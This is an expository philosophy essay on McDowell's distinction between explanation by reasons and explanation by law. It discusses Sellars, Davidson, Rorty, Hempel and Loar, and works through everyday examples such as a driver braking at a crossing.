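# McDowell on the Space of Reasons and the Realm of Law: Two Ways of Making Events Intelligible

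## Where does the contrast between reasons and laws come from?

John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, holds that people can make sense of an event in two ways. Suppose a woman walks out in the middle of a concert. A physiologist can explain the movement of her legs by regularities that connect nerve signals with muscle contractions. A friend can explain that she remembered a pan on the stove, which shows that she had a reason to leave. The friend places her act in what McDowell calls the *space of reasons*, the network of relations in which one thing is a reason for or against another. The physiologist works in the *realm of law*, which covers whatever people understand by showing that it happened as such things regularly happen. McDowell is distinguishing two kinds of understanding, not two kinds of thing in the world.

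The contrast is of interest largely because people feel a strain between its two sides. This strain comes from a picture of nature that many philosophers draw from modern physics. In this picture, as Wright (1996) describes it in *Human Nature*, nature is a web of causes and laws without purpose or meaning, and a complete description of it needs no words for minds or what they do. Anyone who accepts this picture must either find a place in nature for beliefs, meanings and standards of correctness, or deny, as eliminativists do, that such things exist.

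McDowell took the image of a space of reasons from Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and found a counterpart to it in the work of Donald Davidson (1917–2003). He used both ideas to explain how the mind came to look like a philosophical problem.

### Sellars on knowledge

The image goes back to Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, three lectures he gave in London in March 1956 and published the same year. Tyler Burge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, called it "the most influential paper of the period". In it, Sellars criticizes what he named the Myth of the Given. In the form relevant here, this is the idea that knowledge rests on observations that have authority in themselves and presuppose no other knowledge.

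Sellars makes his famous remark about reasons in reply to an objection. He has been asking when a person's report "This is green" expresses knowledge. Reliably producing the words in front of green things is not enough, since a good thermometer is reliable in the same way. The person must also recognise that her reports are reliable. But this seems to start a regress. To know that the thing before her is green, she must know that such reports of hers reliably indicate green things. She could have learned that only from earlier observations, which would have needed the same backing.

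Sellars replies that the objection mistakes what we are doing when we say that Jones knows. We are placing Jones's state in "the logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than giving an "empirical description" of it. So the question is whether Jones can now cite past cases in support of his report. This stops the regress, because he can cite cases he now remembers even if he did not know them for what they were when he was still learning to talk about colours.

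"Logical" here means "conceptual" and has little to do with formal logic. Mitani, in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, glosses the phrase as the "logical (conceptual) space of reasons". This agrees with Sellars's own usage, since a few pages after the famous remark he speaks of the "logical structure" of discourse "in the broadest sense". A logical space in this sense is a family of concepts together with the connections that give them their point. For example, it is part of the concept of knowledge that someone who claims to know a thing owes an answer to the question of how she knows it.

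Sellars's phrase "not an empirical description" is harder to interpret. Early in the essay he says that it is a radical mistake to think epistemic facts can be analysed completely into non-epistemic ones, and he compares this to the "naturalistic fallacy", G. E. Moore's name for the error of defining goodness in natural terms. The comparison could mislead, because many who accepted Moore's point concluded that evaluations state no facts, and a reader might suppose that Sellars thinks the same about knowledge. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, calls Sellars's phrase "perhaps infelicitous". One can find out by observation that somebody knows something, and to say that she knows it is surely to describe her. Sellars himself speaks of epistemic *facts*. McDowell seems right, and his correction leaves Sellars with a claim about concepts, namely that no set of concepts from outside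 the space of reasons can replace the concept of knowledge.

### Davidson on belief and desire

Davidson starts from a different puzzle in *Mental Events* (1970), which is how thoughts and decisions can be causes in the physical world when no strict laws govern them as thoughts and decisions. In addressing it, he argues for a claim about what it takes to ascribe a belief to anyone, and McDowell adopts this claim.

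Davidson argues by analogy with the measurement of length. If *x* is longer than *y*, and *y* is longer than *z*, then *x* is longer than *z*. Suppose a test gave the result that *a* is longer than *b*, *b* longer than *c*, and *c* longer than *a*. One might blame the test or decide that the objects were not rigid, but nobody would claim a discovery about lengths. One could also give up the original principle, but then the concept of length would have no application. Davidson concludes that the principle, with others like it, is partly *constitutive* of the idea of a system of rigid physical objects, meaning that it helps determine what we are talking about when we talk about length.

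Davidson thinks that ascribing beliefs and desires also depends on a background theory. An observer cannot work out a man's beliefs one at a time from what he says or chooses. The man's picking up an umbrella suggests that he expects rain only if we assume that he wants to stay dry and knows what umbrellas are for, and those assumptions depend on others. A belief gets its content from its place among the man's other attitudes. The interpreter therefore looks for an overall account on which the man is by and large consistent, believes truths and wants good things, all by the interpreter's own lights. Davidson insists that this is not an act of charity, because error and irrationality show up only against a background of sense, and "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about". An interpreter who finds no tolerable pattern in the man's attitudes and actions is no longer treating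 him as a person.

This is what Davidson means by the *constitutive ideal of rationality*. It governs interpretation at every stage, and interpretation is never finished. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, the interpreter never has all the possible evidence, and must stay ready to revise her earlier judgments about what someone thinks or means whenever doing so would make better sense of him as a whole.

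According to Davidson, beliefs and the concepts of physical theory both interlock, but they fit together in different ways. Transitivity describes how lengths in fact relate to one another, while rationality is a standard for how a person ought to think, which real people meet only roughly. Davidson takes this to show that no strict law could connect the concepts of belief and desire to physical ones, although he admits that nothing he can say on the subject "deserves to be called a proof".

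### McDowell against Rorty

Sellars and Davidson seem at first to have different topics, since Sellars writes about knowledge and Davidson about the mind in general. Richard Rorty (1931–2007), an American philosopher who counted both among his heroes, preferred to read Sellars narrowly. According to McDowell's *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality* (1998), Rorty took the remark about the space of reasons to mean that the acceptability of a knowledge claim is a matter of "victory in argument". On that reading, the remark makes only the modest point that no special science can predict who will win an argument, so people who want to win one have to argue. Rorty treated Davidson's passage on the constitutive ideal as an aberration that Davidson would do better to drop.

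McDowell replies by citing two passages from Sellars. In one, Sellars counts something's looking red to somebody as an epistemic fact rather than a natural one, yet a thing can look red to a person who does not know it to be red. In the other, Sellars speaks of the epistemic character, "the intentionality", of the expression "thinking of a celestial city". Intentionality means being about something, and merely thinking of a celestial city does not justify or refute a claim. So although "epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge, Sellars applies it to every state that has conceptual content.

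The phrase about the celestial city is slight evidence by itself, since Sellars uses it in passing while warning against treating the sensation of a red triangle as though it were a thought. But the warning would make little sense unless aboutness were what made a state epistemic, and to that extent the passage supports McDowell. McDowell also cites Kant as a precedent. Parts of the *Critique of Pure Reason* read like a book about knowledge, but its main concern is how thought can have objects at all, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

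McDowell calls Sellars's claim and Davidson's "a pretty exact match" when "epistemic" is taken in the wide sense. But he objects to the way Davidson connects his point with W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation, the thesis that rival translations of a language may fit all the evidence and no fact decides between them. McDowell argues that this connection makes the mind seem less factual than the rest of the world. He says that working out what somebody thinks is a way of finding out how things are, just as science is.

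Sellars and Davidson also contrast reasons with different things. Sellars contrasts the epistemic with the "natural" or the "empirical" and says little more about it. Davidson has in mind physics and its laws. McDowell's phrase "realm of law", which he prefers to Rorty's "space of causes", follows Davidson, but he came to think he had relied on it too heavily. In *Mind and World* (1994), his best-known book, he had written as though everything intelligible must fall either under laws or in the space of reasons. He withdraws this in his later paper on Sellars, where he treats placing things under laws as only an especially vivid example of understanding them without appeal to reasons, and allows that there may be others, for instance in biology.

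### How the two kinds of understanding came apart

This does not yet answer Rorty. McDowell remarks that if the thesis is in Sellars as well, Rorty will merely regret that it is in both. Rorty fears that if philosophers single out mental concepts as irreducible in some special way, they will again wonder how anything so peculiar could belong to the ordinary world, and will feel obliged to solve the mind–body problem and refute the sceptic. He and Davidson had hoped to "tell the skeptic to get lost", in Davidson's phrase, and be rid of those obligations.

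McDowell thinks, on the contrary, that we can get rid of the old problems only by seeing where they came from, and that the irreducibility thesis lets us see this. In his history, natural science matured partly by learning to leave something out. Students of nature could once read it as a text with a meaning, but this later stopped counting as science, which became the search for the regularities by which things unfold. The change sharpened a sense that concepts such as belief and intention, which we use to make sense of people as rational, were special. McDowell finds nothing to worry about so far, since the thesis he ascribes to Sellars and Davidson marks a distinction that science needed in order to mature.

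McDowell thinks the trouble began early, when people felt the difference between reasons and laws but did not yet understand it. They tried to treat the mind as a special region within the subject matter of natural science. McDowell reads Descartes in this way, following Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Descartes wanted thoughts to be related in the way parts of a mechanism are, and he wanted those same relations to justify one thought by another. No piece of matter could be special enough for that, so he made the mind immaterial. Ryle mocked the result as "para-mechanical", a second, immaterial mechanism that somehow runs on good reasons. If McDowell is right, the mind–body problem arose when people mistook a difference between two sets of concepts for a difference between two sets of things. Rorty's proposal to discard the difference between the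 concepts would then leave us unable to see the mistake.

McDowell (2013), in *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, says that the contrast was not available before modern times, and that ancient philosophers felt no tension in thinking of knowledge both as a normative status and as the exercise of a natural power. Extracts from the same essay in a course handout, *Naturalism—Week 11*, add that medieval Aristotelians could readily accept that the capacity to know is natural, but had no clear view of how special the concept of such a capacity is. McDowell counts the clear view as a real achievement of the scientific revolution. He thinks the anxiety comes from equating the realm of law with nature, a further step that is easy to take but that science does not require. Jerry Fodor, in his London Review of Books review of *Mind and World*, quotes McDowell's statement of the equation, that "something's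 way of being natural is its position in the realm of law".

McDowell's account is thin as history. He cites no seventeenth-century text for his portrait of Descartes, which he takes from Ryle, and he tells much of the story in terms of what it "would be natural" for people to try at such a stage. The account is better read as a diagnosis, judged by whether it makes the old problems easier to understand. That may be enough to answer Rorty, who complained that the irreducibility thesis can only encourage Cartesian philosophy. A coherent story in which the thesis helps to cure that philosophy meets his complaint, though it does not show that the thesis is true.

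German writers had made a related distinction long before. Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) contrasted explaining (*Erklären*), which he assigned to the natural sciences, with understanding (*Verstehen*), the work of history and the other human sciences. In 1894 he wrote that we explain nature and understand the life of the mind. The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wanted sociology to do both, by grasping the meaning that people attach to their actions and thereby explaining those actions causally. Weber also popularized the idea that science has "disenchanted" the world, which *Unbounded Naturalism*, an article on McDowell, identifies as the basis of McDowell's diagnosis of modern philosophy. Taken literally, Dilthey's distinction differs importantly from McDowell's because it assigns nature to one method and the mind to the other, which is close to the division of subject matter that McDowell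 blames on Descartes.

### Why *Mind and World* needs the contrast

*Mind and World* applies the contrast to perception. When a driver sees a red light and believes that it is red, most people would say that what she sees gives her a reason for the belief. A knock on the head might cause the same belief, but it would give her no reason for it. McDowell wants to keep this difference. Hilary Putnam, in *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity*, reports that McDowell calls his view "minimal empiricism", meaning that experiences justify beliefs about the world and do not merely cause them.

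In a 1999 lecture introducing the view of experience in *Mind and World*, published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), McDowell sets out the difficulty of seeing how experience could justify beliefs. Thinking is about the world only if the world can show it to be right or wrong, and it seems that the world can do this only through the impressions it makes on people's senses. Quine said that beliefs must face a "tribunal of experience". But an impression is a natural event, such as the effect of light on an eye. If Sellars is right that justification belongs in a logical space of its own, then treating a natural event as a justification looks like a case of the naturalistic fallacy. McDowell thinks that Quine commits this fallacy when he describes experience as the irritation of nerve endings and still expects it to count for or against beliefs.

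Together, these thoughts imply that no belief could be about the world at all. This is worse than scepticism, because the sceptic grants that people have beliefs about an external world and asks whether any of them amount to knowledge. In *The Engaged Intellect; Having the World in View*, a review of two later collections by McDowell, deVries explains that McDowell is addressing the deeper problem of how thought can concern an objective world in the first place. Since thought plainly does, we must reject one of the premises.

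Davidson gives up the idea that experience is a tribunal for our beliefs, because he thinks the senses cause beliefs but do not justify them. McDowell keeps this idea. He holds that an impression can be natural and still belong to the space of reasons, since he does not equate nature with the realm of law. When the driver sees that the light is red, her experience is an event in nature, but it also draws on concepts that she acquired with her language and that have become, in his phrase, "second nature" to her. The experience has the same content as the judgment "the light is red", so it can support that judgment as one thought supports another.

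McDowell claims an advantage over Davidson here. Davidson just tells a person who is drawn to both premises to drop one of them, while McDowell tries to explain why the premise he rejects was tempting. The natural sciences study nature and leave reasons out, so it was easy to conclude that nature contains no reasons. This explanation supports McDowell's diagnosis, but it gives less support to his positive view of experience, because one could accept the explanation and still doubt that what the driver sees has the content of a judgment.

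## How does each kind of explanation make an event intelligible?

Suppose a woman is driving when a man steps onto a pedestrian crossing ahead of her. She presses the brake pedal and the car stops short of him. A physiologist and a passenger could both explain why the pedal went down, but their explanations would have very little in common.

### The braking explained by law

The philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the usual model of explanation by law in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In their view, we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and *antecedent conditions*, which are particular facts that hold before the event or at the same time. Their first example is a thermometer in hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the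 mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. Anyone who knows these facts about the thermometer, and the laws of heat conduction and expansion, can deduce both the drop and the rise.

With invented figures, an explanation of this form for the brake pedal looks like this:

- **Conditions:** A rapid burst of nerve impulses reaches the driver's calf muscle. The muscle is healthy and rested. Her foot is on the pedal, which resists with a force of 50 newtons.
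- **Laws:** Whenever impulses arrive at that rate, a healthy and rested calf muscle contracts and pushes the foot down with at least 100 newtons. Whenever the push on a pedal exceeds its resistance, the pedal moves.
- **Event:** The pedal goes down.

The last line follows from the others. A physiologist could extend the explanation back through the driver's brain to the light that reached her eyes, and an engineer could extend it forward to the motion of the car. If the car is moving at 14 metres a second and the friction between tyres and dry road is 0.7 of the car's weight, hard braking slows it by about 6.9 metres per second every second. A body that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so the car travels about 14 metres.

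Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must require the laws, the premises must be testable by observation, and the premises must be true. If new evidence overturns a law, then on their view an explanation that relied on it was never correct, however well the older evidence supported that explanation.

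Few explanations in physiology or elsewhere look this tidy. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, compares his schema to the logician's ideal of a proof, which working mathematicians seldom write out in full. Someone who explains that butter melted because it was in a hot pan harmlessly leaves out a law that everybody knows. Hempel also accepts explanations that use statistical laws and show only that the event was very probable. This brings him closer to McDowell, who speaks more loosely of what generally tends to happen.

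### The braking explained by reasons

If a spasm in the driver's leg had pushed the pedal down, the physiologist could have explained it in much the same way. The passenger would have had nothing to add, because the driver would not have *done* anything. Davidson distinguishes actions from other movements by requiring that the agent's beliefs and desires both cause and rationalise the movement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on anomalous monism. Beliefs and desires rationalise a movement when they show what made it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

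The passenger explains that the driver saw a man step out. She believed that the car would hit him unless it slowed down, and that pressing the pedal would slow it. She wanted very much not to hurt him. To someone who believes and wants these things, braking is the thing to do. The passenger could also give a reason against braking too sharply, such as a lorry close behind, which would explain why the driver began early and pressed gently. In his 1999 lecture in Willaschek's volume, McDowell describes this way of understanding behaviour as placing it among "rational considerations for and against" it.

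The passenger's explanation depends on *what* the driver believed and wanted. The driver believed that the car would hit the man unless it slowed, and that the pedal would slow it. These two claims together support pressing the pedal, much as premises support a conclusion. Suppose instead that drivers braked whenever they thought of Paris. A psychologist who discovered this could predict when they would brake, but the thought of Paris would not show anyone what reason there was to brake.

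McDowell's best-known statement of the contrast is in "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985), and Macdonald quotes both halves of it in *The Two Natures*. McDowell says that concepts of *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so, have their "proper home" in explanations that make things intelligible by showing them "to be, or approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". The other style of explanation represents a thing's coming about as "a particular instance of how things generally tend to happen". The rational "ought" need not be moral. A burglar who brakes outside a dark house because he thinks the owners are away is also doing what he rationally ought to do, given what he is after.

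In his 1998 paper on Davidson and Sellars, McDowell distinguishes the two ways of understanding by the kind of pattern in which each places a thing. An explanation by law fits the thing into the regular course that such things take. An explanation by reasons fits it into "the pattern of a life led by an agent", someone able to guide her conduct and thinking by an ideal of rationality. The driver's braking belongs with much else in her life, such as the way she slows down near schools and what she tells her son about speeding.

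The 1998 version also makes clearer that the agent herself tries to meet the standard, because McDowell speaks there of seeing a phenomenon as an agent's attempt to live up to an ideal. The 1985 wording could describe an observer who measures the driver against a standard that means nothing to her. The driver tries to meet a standard, whereas her calf muscle conforms to the laws of physiology without trying to. McDowell can hardly mean that she goes through an argument before she brakes, since she has no time to. It seems enough that she could say afterwards why she braked, and that she would have acted differently if she had seen that the crossing was empty.

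### Where the two explanations differ

The passenger and the physiologist both explain the driver's braking by facts that held before the pedal moved. The passenger's explanation can seem to look to the future, because the driver brakes *in order to* spare the man. But Hempel and Oppenheim point out that a goal somebody never reaches cannot have produced her action. Her desire for the goal and her belief about how to reach it come before the action, and Hempel and Oppenheim count both among the antecedent conditions. The physiologist also needs a law, while the passenger states none and would find it hard to supply one. Hempel thinks that explanations like the passenger's still rely on a law, but that claim needs a separate argument.

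The passenger's explanation also works when the driver is mistaken in some ways. If the "man" was only the shadow of a tree, the passenger will say that the driver *thought* a man was stepping out. This explains her braking as well as a real man would have, because her false belief gave her the same grounds for braking.

A strict explanation by law succeeds when the event follows from true premises. It is less clear what an explanation by reasons has to achieve. The philosopher of history William Dray says that it must show the action to have been "the thing to have done" for the reasons given. Hempel objects that there is often no single thing to do. In his example, you may draw one metal ball, unseen, from one of two urns. One urn contains platinum and lead balls in unknown proportions, and the other contains gold and silver. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead in the ratio 1000 :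 100 : 10 : 1. You would draw from the gold and silver if you wanted the worst outcome to be as good as possible, but from the platinum and lead if you wanted the best outcome to be as good as possible. Hempel adds that every rule so far proposed for such choices breaks some requirement that seems essential to rational choice, and that the requirements contradict one another.

We can still understand either choice. One person hoped for platinum and another feared getting lead. Each explanation succeeds without showing that the other choice would have been irrational. This counts against Dray's phrase, and it would count against McDowell's too if "as they rationally ought to be" meant that reason left no alternative. McDowell's formulation is more plausible if it requires only that the agent's reasons supported what she did. The driver's reasons for braking explain why she braked, even if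 she could reasonably have swerved into an empty lane instead.

The two kinds of explanation differ most clearly when things do not go as expected. Suppose the impulses arrive and the muscle is healthy and rested, but it fails to contract. If those conditions really held, the supposed law is false, and the physiologist has to correct it rather than blame the muscle. Now suppose the driver sees the man, knows what the pedal is for and wants to spare him, but drives on. Her failure would refute the generalisation that drivers in her position always brake. But it would not show that such drivers have no reason to brake, and we would criticise her for not doing so.

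We may, however, have been wrong about what she believed or wanted. Hempel, like Davidson, holds that we can test claims about beliefs and desires against behaviour only in combination. When a man who seems to think the streets are slushy leaves his galoshes at home, we can nearly always interpret him as rational by revising our view of what he believes or wants. If we *always* did this, nobody would ever count as irrational, and there would be nothing to criticise.

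Hempel thinks that we sometimes have good evidence against such a revision. People overlook things they know, lose sight of some of their aims, or make mistakes in working out what to do, especially when they are tired, rushed or upset. A driver may know that her hired car has weak brakes, forget it for a moment, and brake too late. We would still say that she knew about the brakes and should have remembered them.

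Hempel and Oppenheim also hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Macdonald takes McDowell to hold that explanations of human action by reasons are "not predictive". Taken literally, this is too strong, since people do use reasons to predict actions. The man on the crossing probably stepped out because he expected the driver to brake, thinking she would see good reason to. A more defensible claim is that such an explanation can succeed even if it could not have supported a prediction. A passenger who could not have predicted whether the driver would brake or swerve can still understand why she braked.

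Hempel and Oppenheim would be suspicious of this. In their example, a town has been heavily bombed for a long time, and we find it as easy to understand if the townspeople become defiant as if their morale collapses. They say an explanation that would have suited either outcome tells us little unless testable laws or theories support it. This is a fair warning against relying on a feeling of sympathy. But when we explain an action by reasons, we ascribe particular beliefs and desires to the agent, and evidence can count against these even when we have no law to predict the action. If it turns out that the driver was looking at her phone when the man stepped out, the passenger's explanation is false, even if it sounded sensible.

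### How bad reasons can explain

Hempel points out that when people call an action rational, they both put forward a hypothesis about the reasons for which the agent acted and judge that the action was a sensible way to pursue her ends, given what she believed. He borrows an example from Quentin Gibson, in which a man walks round a ladder because he believes, without evidence, that walking under it would bring him bad luck. Gibson says that the man acts irrationally. Hempel replies that to explain the detour we need to know what the man believes but not his grounds for believing it, and that given his belief he acts quite reasonably.

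Gibson and Hempel disagree less than they seem to, because Gibson is criticising the belief, while Hempel is considering the step from the belief to the detour, which is sound. McDowell's formulation fits the detour in the same way, but it fits the belief less well, since people ought not to believe things without evidence. The man may still have some reason for his belief. Perhaps he heard about ladders from his grandmother, who was right about most things. But if we keep asking why he believes it, his reasons may run out, and then we can only describe how people tend to acquire such beliefs.

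Weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement, is a harder case because the fault lies in the step from judgement to action. Suppose the driver has decided never to read messages at the wheel. On the way home her phone lights up. She thinks she should leave it alone, but she picks it up because she wants to know whether her daughter has arrived safely. This desire explains why she picked up the phone, since it shows what she saw in doing so. But it does not explain why she picked it up *rather than* leaving it, because she thought the reasons for leaving it were stronger. To explain that, we may have to mention how tired she was, or how hard it is to break a habit.

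McDowell's phrase "or approximate to being" allows for such cases but leaves open how rough the approximation may be. Davidson's view that we can recognise error only against a background of sense suggests that the limit applies to the person as a whole, not to each act. We can recognise that the driver acted against her judgement this time because she usually does what she thinks best. If her actions hardly ever had anything to do with her supposed judgements, we would have little reason to say she had made them.

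### Having a reason and acting on it

In the original example, the man on the crossing both justifies the braking and explains it. But a reason can do one without the other. Suppose the driver never saw him and braked only because she wanted to read a shop sign. His being there was still a good reason to brake, but it does not explain why she braked. Her *operative reason*, the reason for which she acted, was that she wanted to read the sign. In the ladder example, the man's belief about bad luck is his operative reason for the detour but does little to justify it.

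Hempel uses this gap against Dray. If we learn that the driver was in a situation where braking was appropriate, we can conclude that braking would have been rational, but not that she braked. To challenge the passenger's explanation, we should ask whether *she* was inclined to regard braking as the right thing to do, not whether it really was. Hempel concludes that approving of an action cannot by itself explain it, and he seems to be right. McDowell can accept this if showing that an act is as it rationally ought to be includes showing that the agent did it in the light of the reasons for it, and his 1998 wording suggests that it does.

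Sometimes even the agent's own point of view does not settle which reason she acted on. Suppose the driver sees both the man and a police car parked beside the crossing. She does not want to hurt him or get a fine, and she knows that each desire gives her a reason to brake. She may have braked for the man's sake, to avoid the fine, or for both reasons, and what we think of her will depend on which it was. A complete list of what she saw, believed and wanted would be the same in all three cases. Davidson answers that the reason she acted on is the one that *caused* her to brake.

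## Why not restate explanations by reasons as explanations by law?

If the driver's wish to spare the man caused her to brake, there may be a law that connects wishes like hers with braking. A psychologist who found that law could, it seems, replace the passenger's explanation with one of the physiologist's kind. McDowell thinks the replacement would lose what the passenger had explained. He combines an argument of Davidson's with one of his own. In the steps below, a *strict* law has no exceptions and needs no qualification such as "other things being equal".

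1. Anyone who ascribes beliefs and desires to a person must try to make the best overall sense of her as rational, and must be ready to revise earlier ascriptions for that purpose.
2. Nobody who ascribes physical states to a thing has to make rational sense of it.
3. If a strict law linked a belief with a physical state, the physical state would settle whether a person had the belief, whatever made the best sense of her.
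4. So no strict law links beliefs, described as beliefs, with physical states.
5. To explain an act or belief by reasons is to show that it is, at least roughly, as it ought to be. To explain it by law is to show that such things generally happen.
6. A statement of what generally happens does not tell us what anyone ought to think or do.
7. So an explanation by law cannot do the work of an explanation by reasons.

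Davidson supplies the first four steps and McDowell the other three. McDowell offers his steps as a way of understanding Davidson's, but one could accept McDowell's steps while rejecting everything Davidson says about laws.

### Making sense of a person as a whole

Suppose a man waters his lawn every evening in August, and his neighbour concludes that he wants green grass. In September he digs up the lawn to plant garlic. The neighbour realises that he was watering to soften the ground, and she revises her view of what he wanted. In the passage that McDowell discusses, Davidson says that every interpreter must be ready to make such revisions "in the light of considerations of overall cogency".

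The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes two requirements for how much rationality we must find in other people. The strong one is to agree with them as far as possible, and the weaker one is to avoid ascribing errors to them that we cannot explain. The weaker is more plausible. If the man had read a bad gardening book, his neighbour could reasonably ascribe a false belief about lawns to him. But she could not suppose that he was wrong about nearly everything, because then endlessly many stories would fit what he did equally well. For example, he might have watered the grass because he wanted to kill it and thought that water was poisonous. Campbell objects that one belief can cause another with no rational connection between them. This is true, but anyone who describes such a case has already said what the person believes, and could know this only if most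 of that person's thinking made sense.

Even after the neighbour has ruled out wild interpretations, more than one may remain. Davidson's argument does not need this indeterminacy, which comes from Quine, though it can seem to. If two complete schemes of interpretation fit all the evidence, we could pick one and keep to it, as we pick Celsius over Fahrenheit, and look for laws stated in its terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we could instead frame the laws in terms of whatever the rival schemes have in common. Davidson himself grants that we could choose a scheme arbitrarily. He objects that we would have to choose one that suited all *possible* evidence, and we never have all of it. His argument therefore depends on the need for continuing revision, and McDowell can drop indeterminacy without weakening the argument. McDowell also has a motive for dropping it, since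 he wants to say that the neighbour found out a fact about the man.

Physicists also discard a thermometer reading that clashes with everything else they know, but the standard of rationality applies to their theory of the thermometer, not to the mercury. For McDowell, as for Davidson, beliefs and desires differ because they are themselves held together by rationality. With that clarification, the second step seems secure.

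The third step is the weak one. People once recognised gold by its colour and weight, but chemists later discovered its atomic structure, which now settles whether something is gold even when its colour suggests otherwise. It is not obvious why neuroscientists could not do the same for belief. Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, explains that for Davidson this would change the subject, because once we let a physical test overrule the demand to make sense of the person, we are no longer ascribing beliefs. This reply has some force. If a brain scan indicated that the gardener thought water was poisonous to grass, while all he said and did suggested otherwise, we would distrust the scan. But the reductionist expects that an accurate scan would never conflict with a good interpretation. Davidson has to show that such conflicts are bound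 to be possible. His remarks about revision do not show this, because they may describe only how we find out about beliefs while we lack a better method.

### Someone who does not draw the conclusion

Jaegwon Kim (1985) tried to supply what is missing. He holds that, for any statements *p* and *q*, a person who believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q* necessarily believes *q*, because we could make no sense of someone who did not. Suppose strict laws paired the first two beliefs with a brain state *A*, and the belief that *q* with a brain state *B*. We could then substitute the brain states for the beliefs and derive that anyone in state *A* is necessarily in state *B*. But which brain states go together is contingent, so Kim concludes that there are no such laws.

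The substitution is doubtful. Every square necessarily has four sides, but if all and only the squares in a room happen to be red, it does not follow that the red things in the room necessarily have four sides. Laws of nature are more than coincidences of this kind, but Kim himself regards them as contingent, so it is unclear whether they can transmit the stronger kind of necessity.

Kim's starting point is doubtful as well. Ann knows that it is Monday, and she knows that if it is Monday the museum is shut. She takes the bus to the museum anyway and is annoyed to find the door locked. She believed *p*, and believed that *p* implies *q*, but she never put the two together. We can still make sense of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues more generally that Kim has moved from what a person *should* believe to what she *will* believe. It also considers a repaired version, on which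 people necessarily draw such conclusions *other things being equal*. It finds this version promising but leaves the doubt about substitution unresolved.

Ann's case supports McDowell's steps more than Davidson's. Like the driver who saw the man and drove on, she is an exception to a generalisation about what people do, but the standard she fails to meet still holds. That standard is *modus ponens*, the rule of inference from *p* and "*p* implies *q*" to *q*. Strictly, the rule establishes only that the museum is shut if both her premises are true, not that she should believe it is shut. If she had seen crowds walking in, it might have been better to doubt that it was Monday.

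Suppose a psychologist now discovers a strict law that people draw conclusions of this sort unless they have slept for less than five hours. Ann slept for four. The law explains her failure as well as it explains other people's success, but it doesn't identify anything that went wrong on the bus. Yet Ann overlooked something she had excellent reason to believe, and she would readily admit it. Brink reports that McDowell calls this the "critical dimension" of explanation by reasons. However much the psychologist added to her law, it would still lack this dimension.

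The contrast between what people should think and what they do think is not complete, however, since we can ascribe beliefs only to people who are mostly rational. Colin McGinn (1993), whose view Brink discusses, treats the laws of logic as psychological laws with exceptions, so that people believe what they logically ought to, other things being equal. McDowell could accept this generalisation. But if we use it only as a generalisation, we learn only that Ann's inferences are typical. A law that people who think of Paris usually brake would explain braking in the same way. We have to see that Ann's conclusion follows from her premises to understand what justifies it.

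### Loar's functionalism

McDowell wrote "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" partly in answer to Brian Loar's *Mind and Meaning* (1981). Loar was a *functionalist*, who held that a state's causal role makes it the belief that it is raining. This role consists of what usually produces the state and what the state produces together with other states. The functionalist describes this role without mental terms and then looks for the physical state that fills it.

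Loar agrees with Davidson that we cannot ascribe beliefs without finding some logical order among them, but he thinks a physical system could have the same order. One of his requirements is that a person who believes *p and q* does not also believe *not-p*. A brain could meet this requirement by having a separate state for each belief, wired so that the two states never occur together. This seems to be a counterexample to Davidson's claim that the constraints of rationality have "no echo in physical theory".

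McDowell replies that it echoes very little. Loar admits that his requirements are minimal, and that someone could meet them without being "even rudimentarily proficient at making inferences". A deductive thinker tries to respect what follows from what *in general*, which any actual thinker grasps imperfectly. According to McDowell, a theory like Loar's can describe only the steps that minds are prone to take. Anyone who tried to derive from it the standard that makes some of those steps better than others would be committing a kind of naturalistic fallacy.

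Brink reports that McDowell also claims "something like proof" that a physical system cannot match the standard, because there is no mechanical test for logical validity in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing established this in 1936 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". No procedure can determine, for every argument of that logic and in finitely many steps, whether it is valid. But Kurt Gödel had already proved that a fixed set of rules suffices to derive the conclusion of every valid first-order argument from its premises. The theorem rules out only a procedure that also identifies every invalid argument. Nobody has shown that human beings can do better than a machine here, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a physical system could not match a human reasoner.

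Loar could also reply that it is the job of logicians to say what follows from what. His theory identifies which physical states are which beliefs, and anyone can then use logic to criticise those beliefs. McDowell's best answer is that a logical relation can itself help explain why someone holds a belief. Suppose Ann's brother believes that the museum is shut *because* this follows from two other things he believes. The fact that it follows is then part of the explanation of his belief. On Loar's theory, one state produces another and their contents also happen to be logically related, but the relation adds nothing to the explanation. McDowell sees a second advantage in his own view. Loar must accept as a brute fact that his requirements hold of every mind, while McDowell can say that we could not make sense of a creature that violated them.

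### Does it matter whether we can write the principles down?

McDowell's complaint about Loar's short list suggests that no list would be long enough. He had already made a similar argument about ethics in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), where he says that a person who applied a moral code mechanically would sooner or later do the wrong thing, however carefully the code was drawn up. For example, "Tell your friends the truth about their work" is good advice, but not on the morning of a friend's wedding. If we added an exception for weddings, we would then find that we needed another. McDowell calls what a good person knows *uncodifiable* because no set of general principles captures it.

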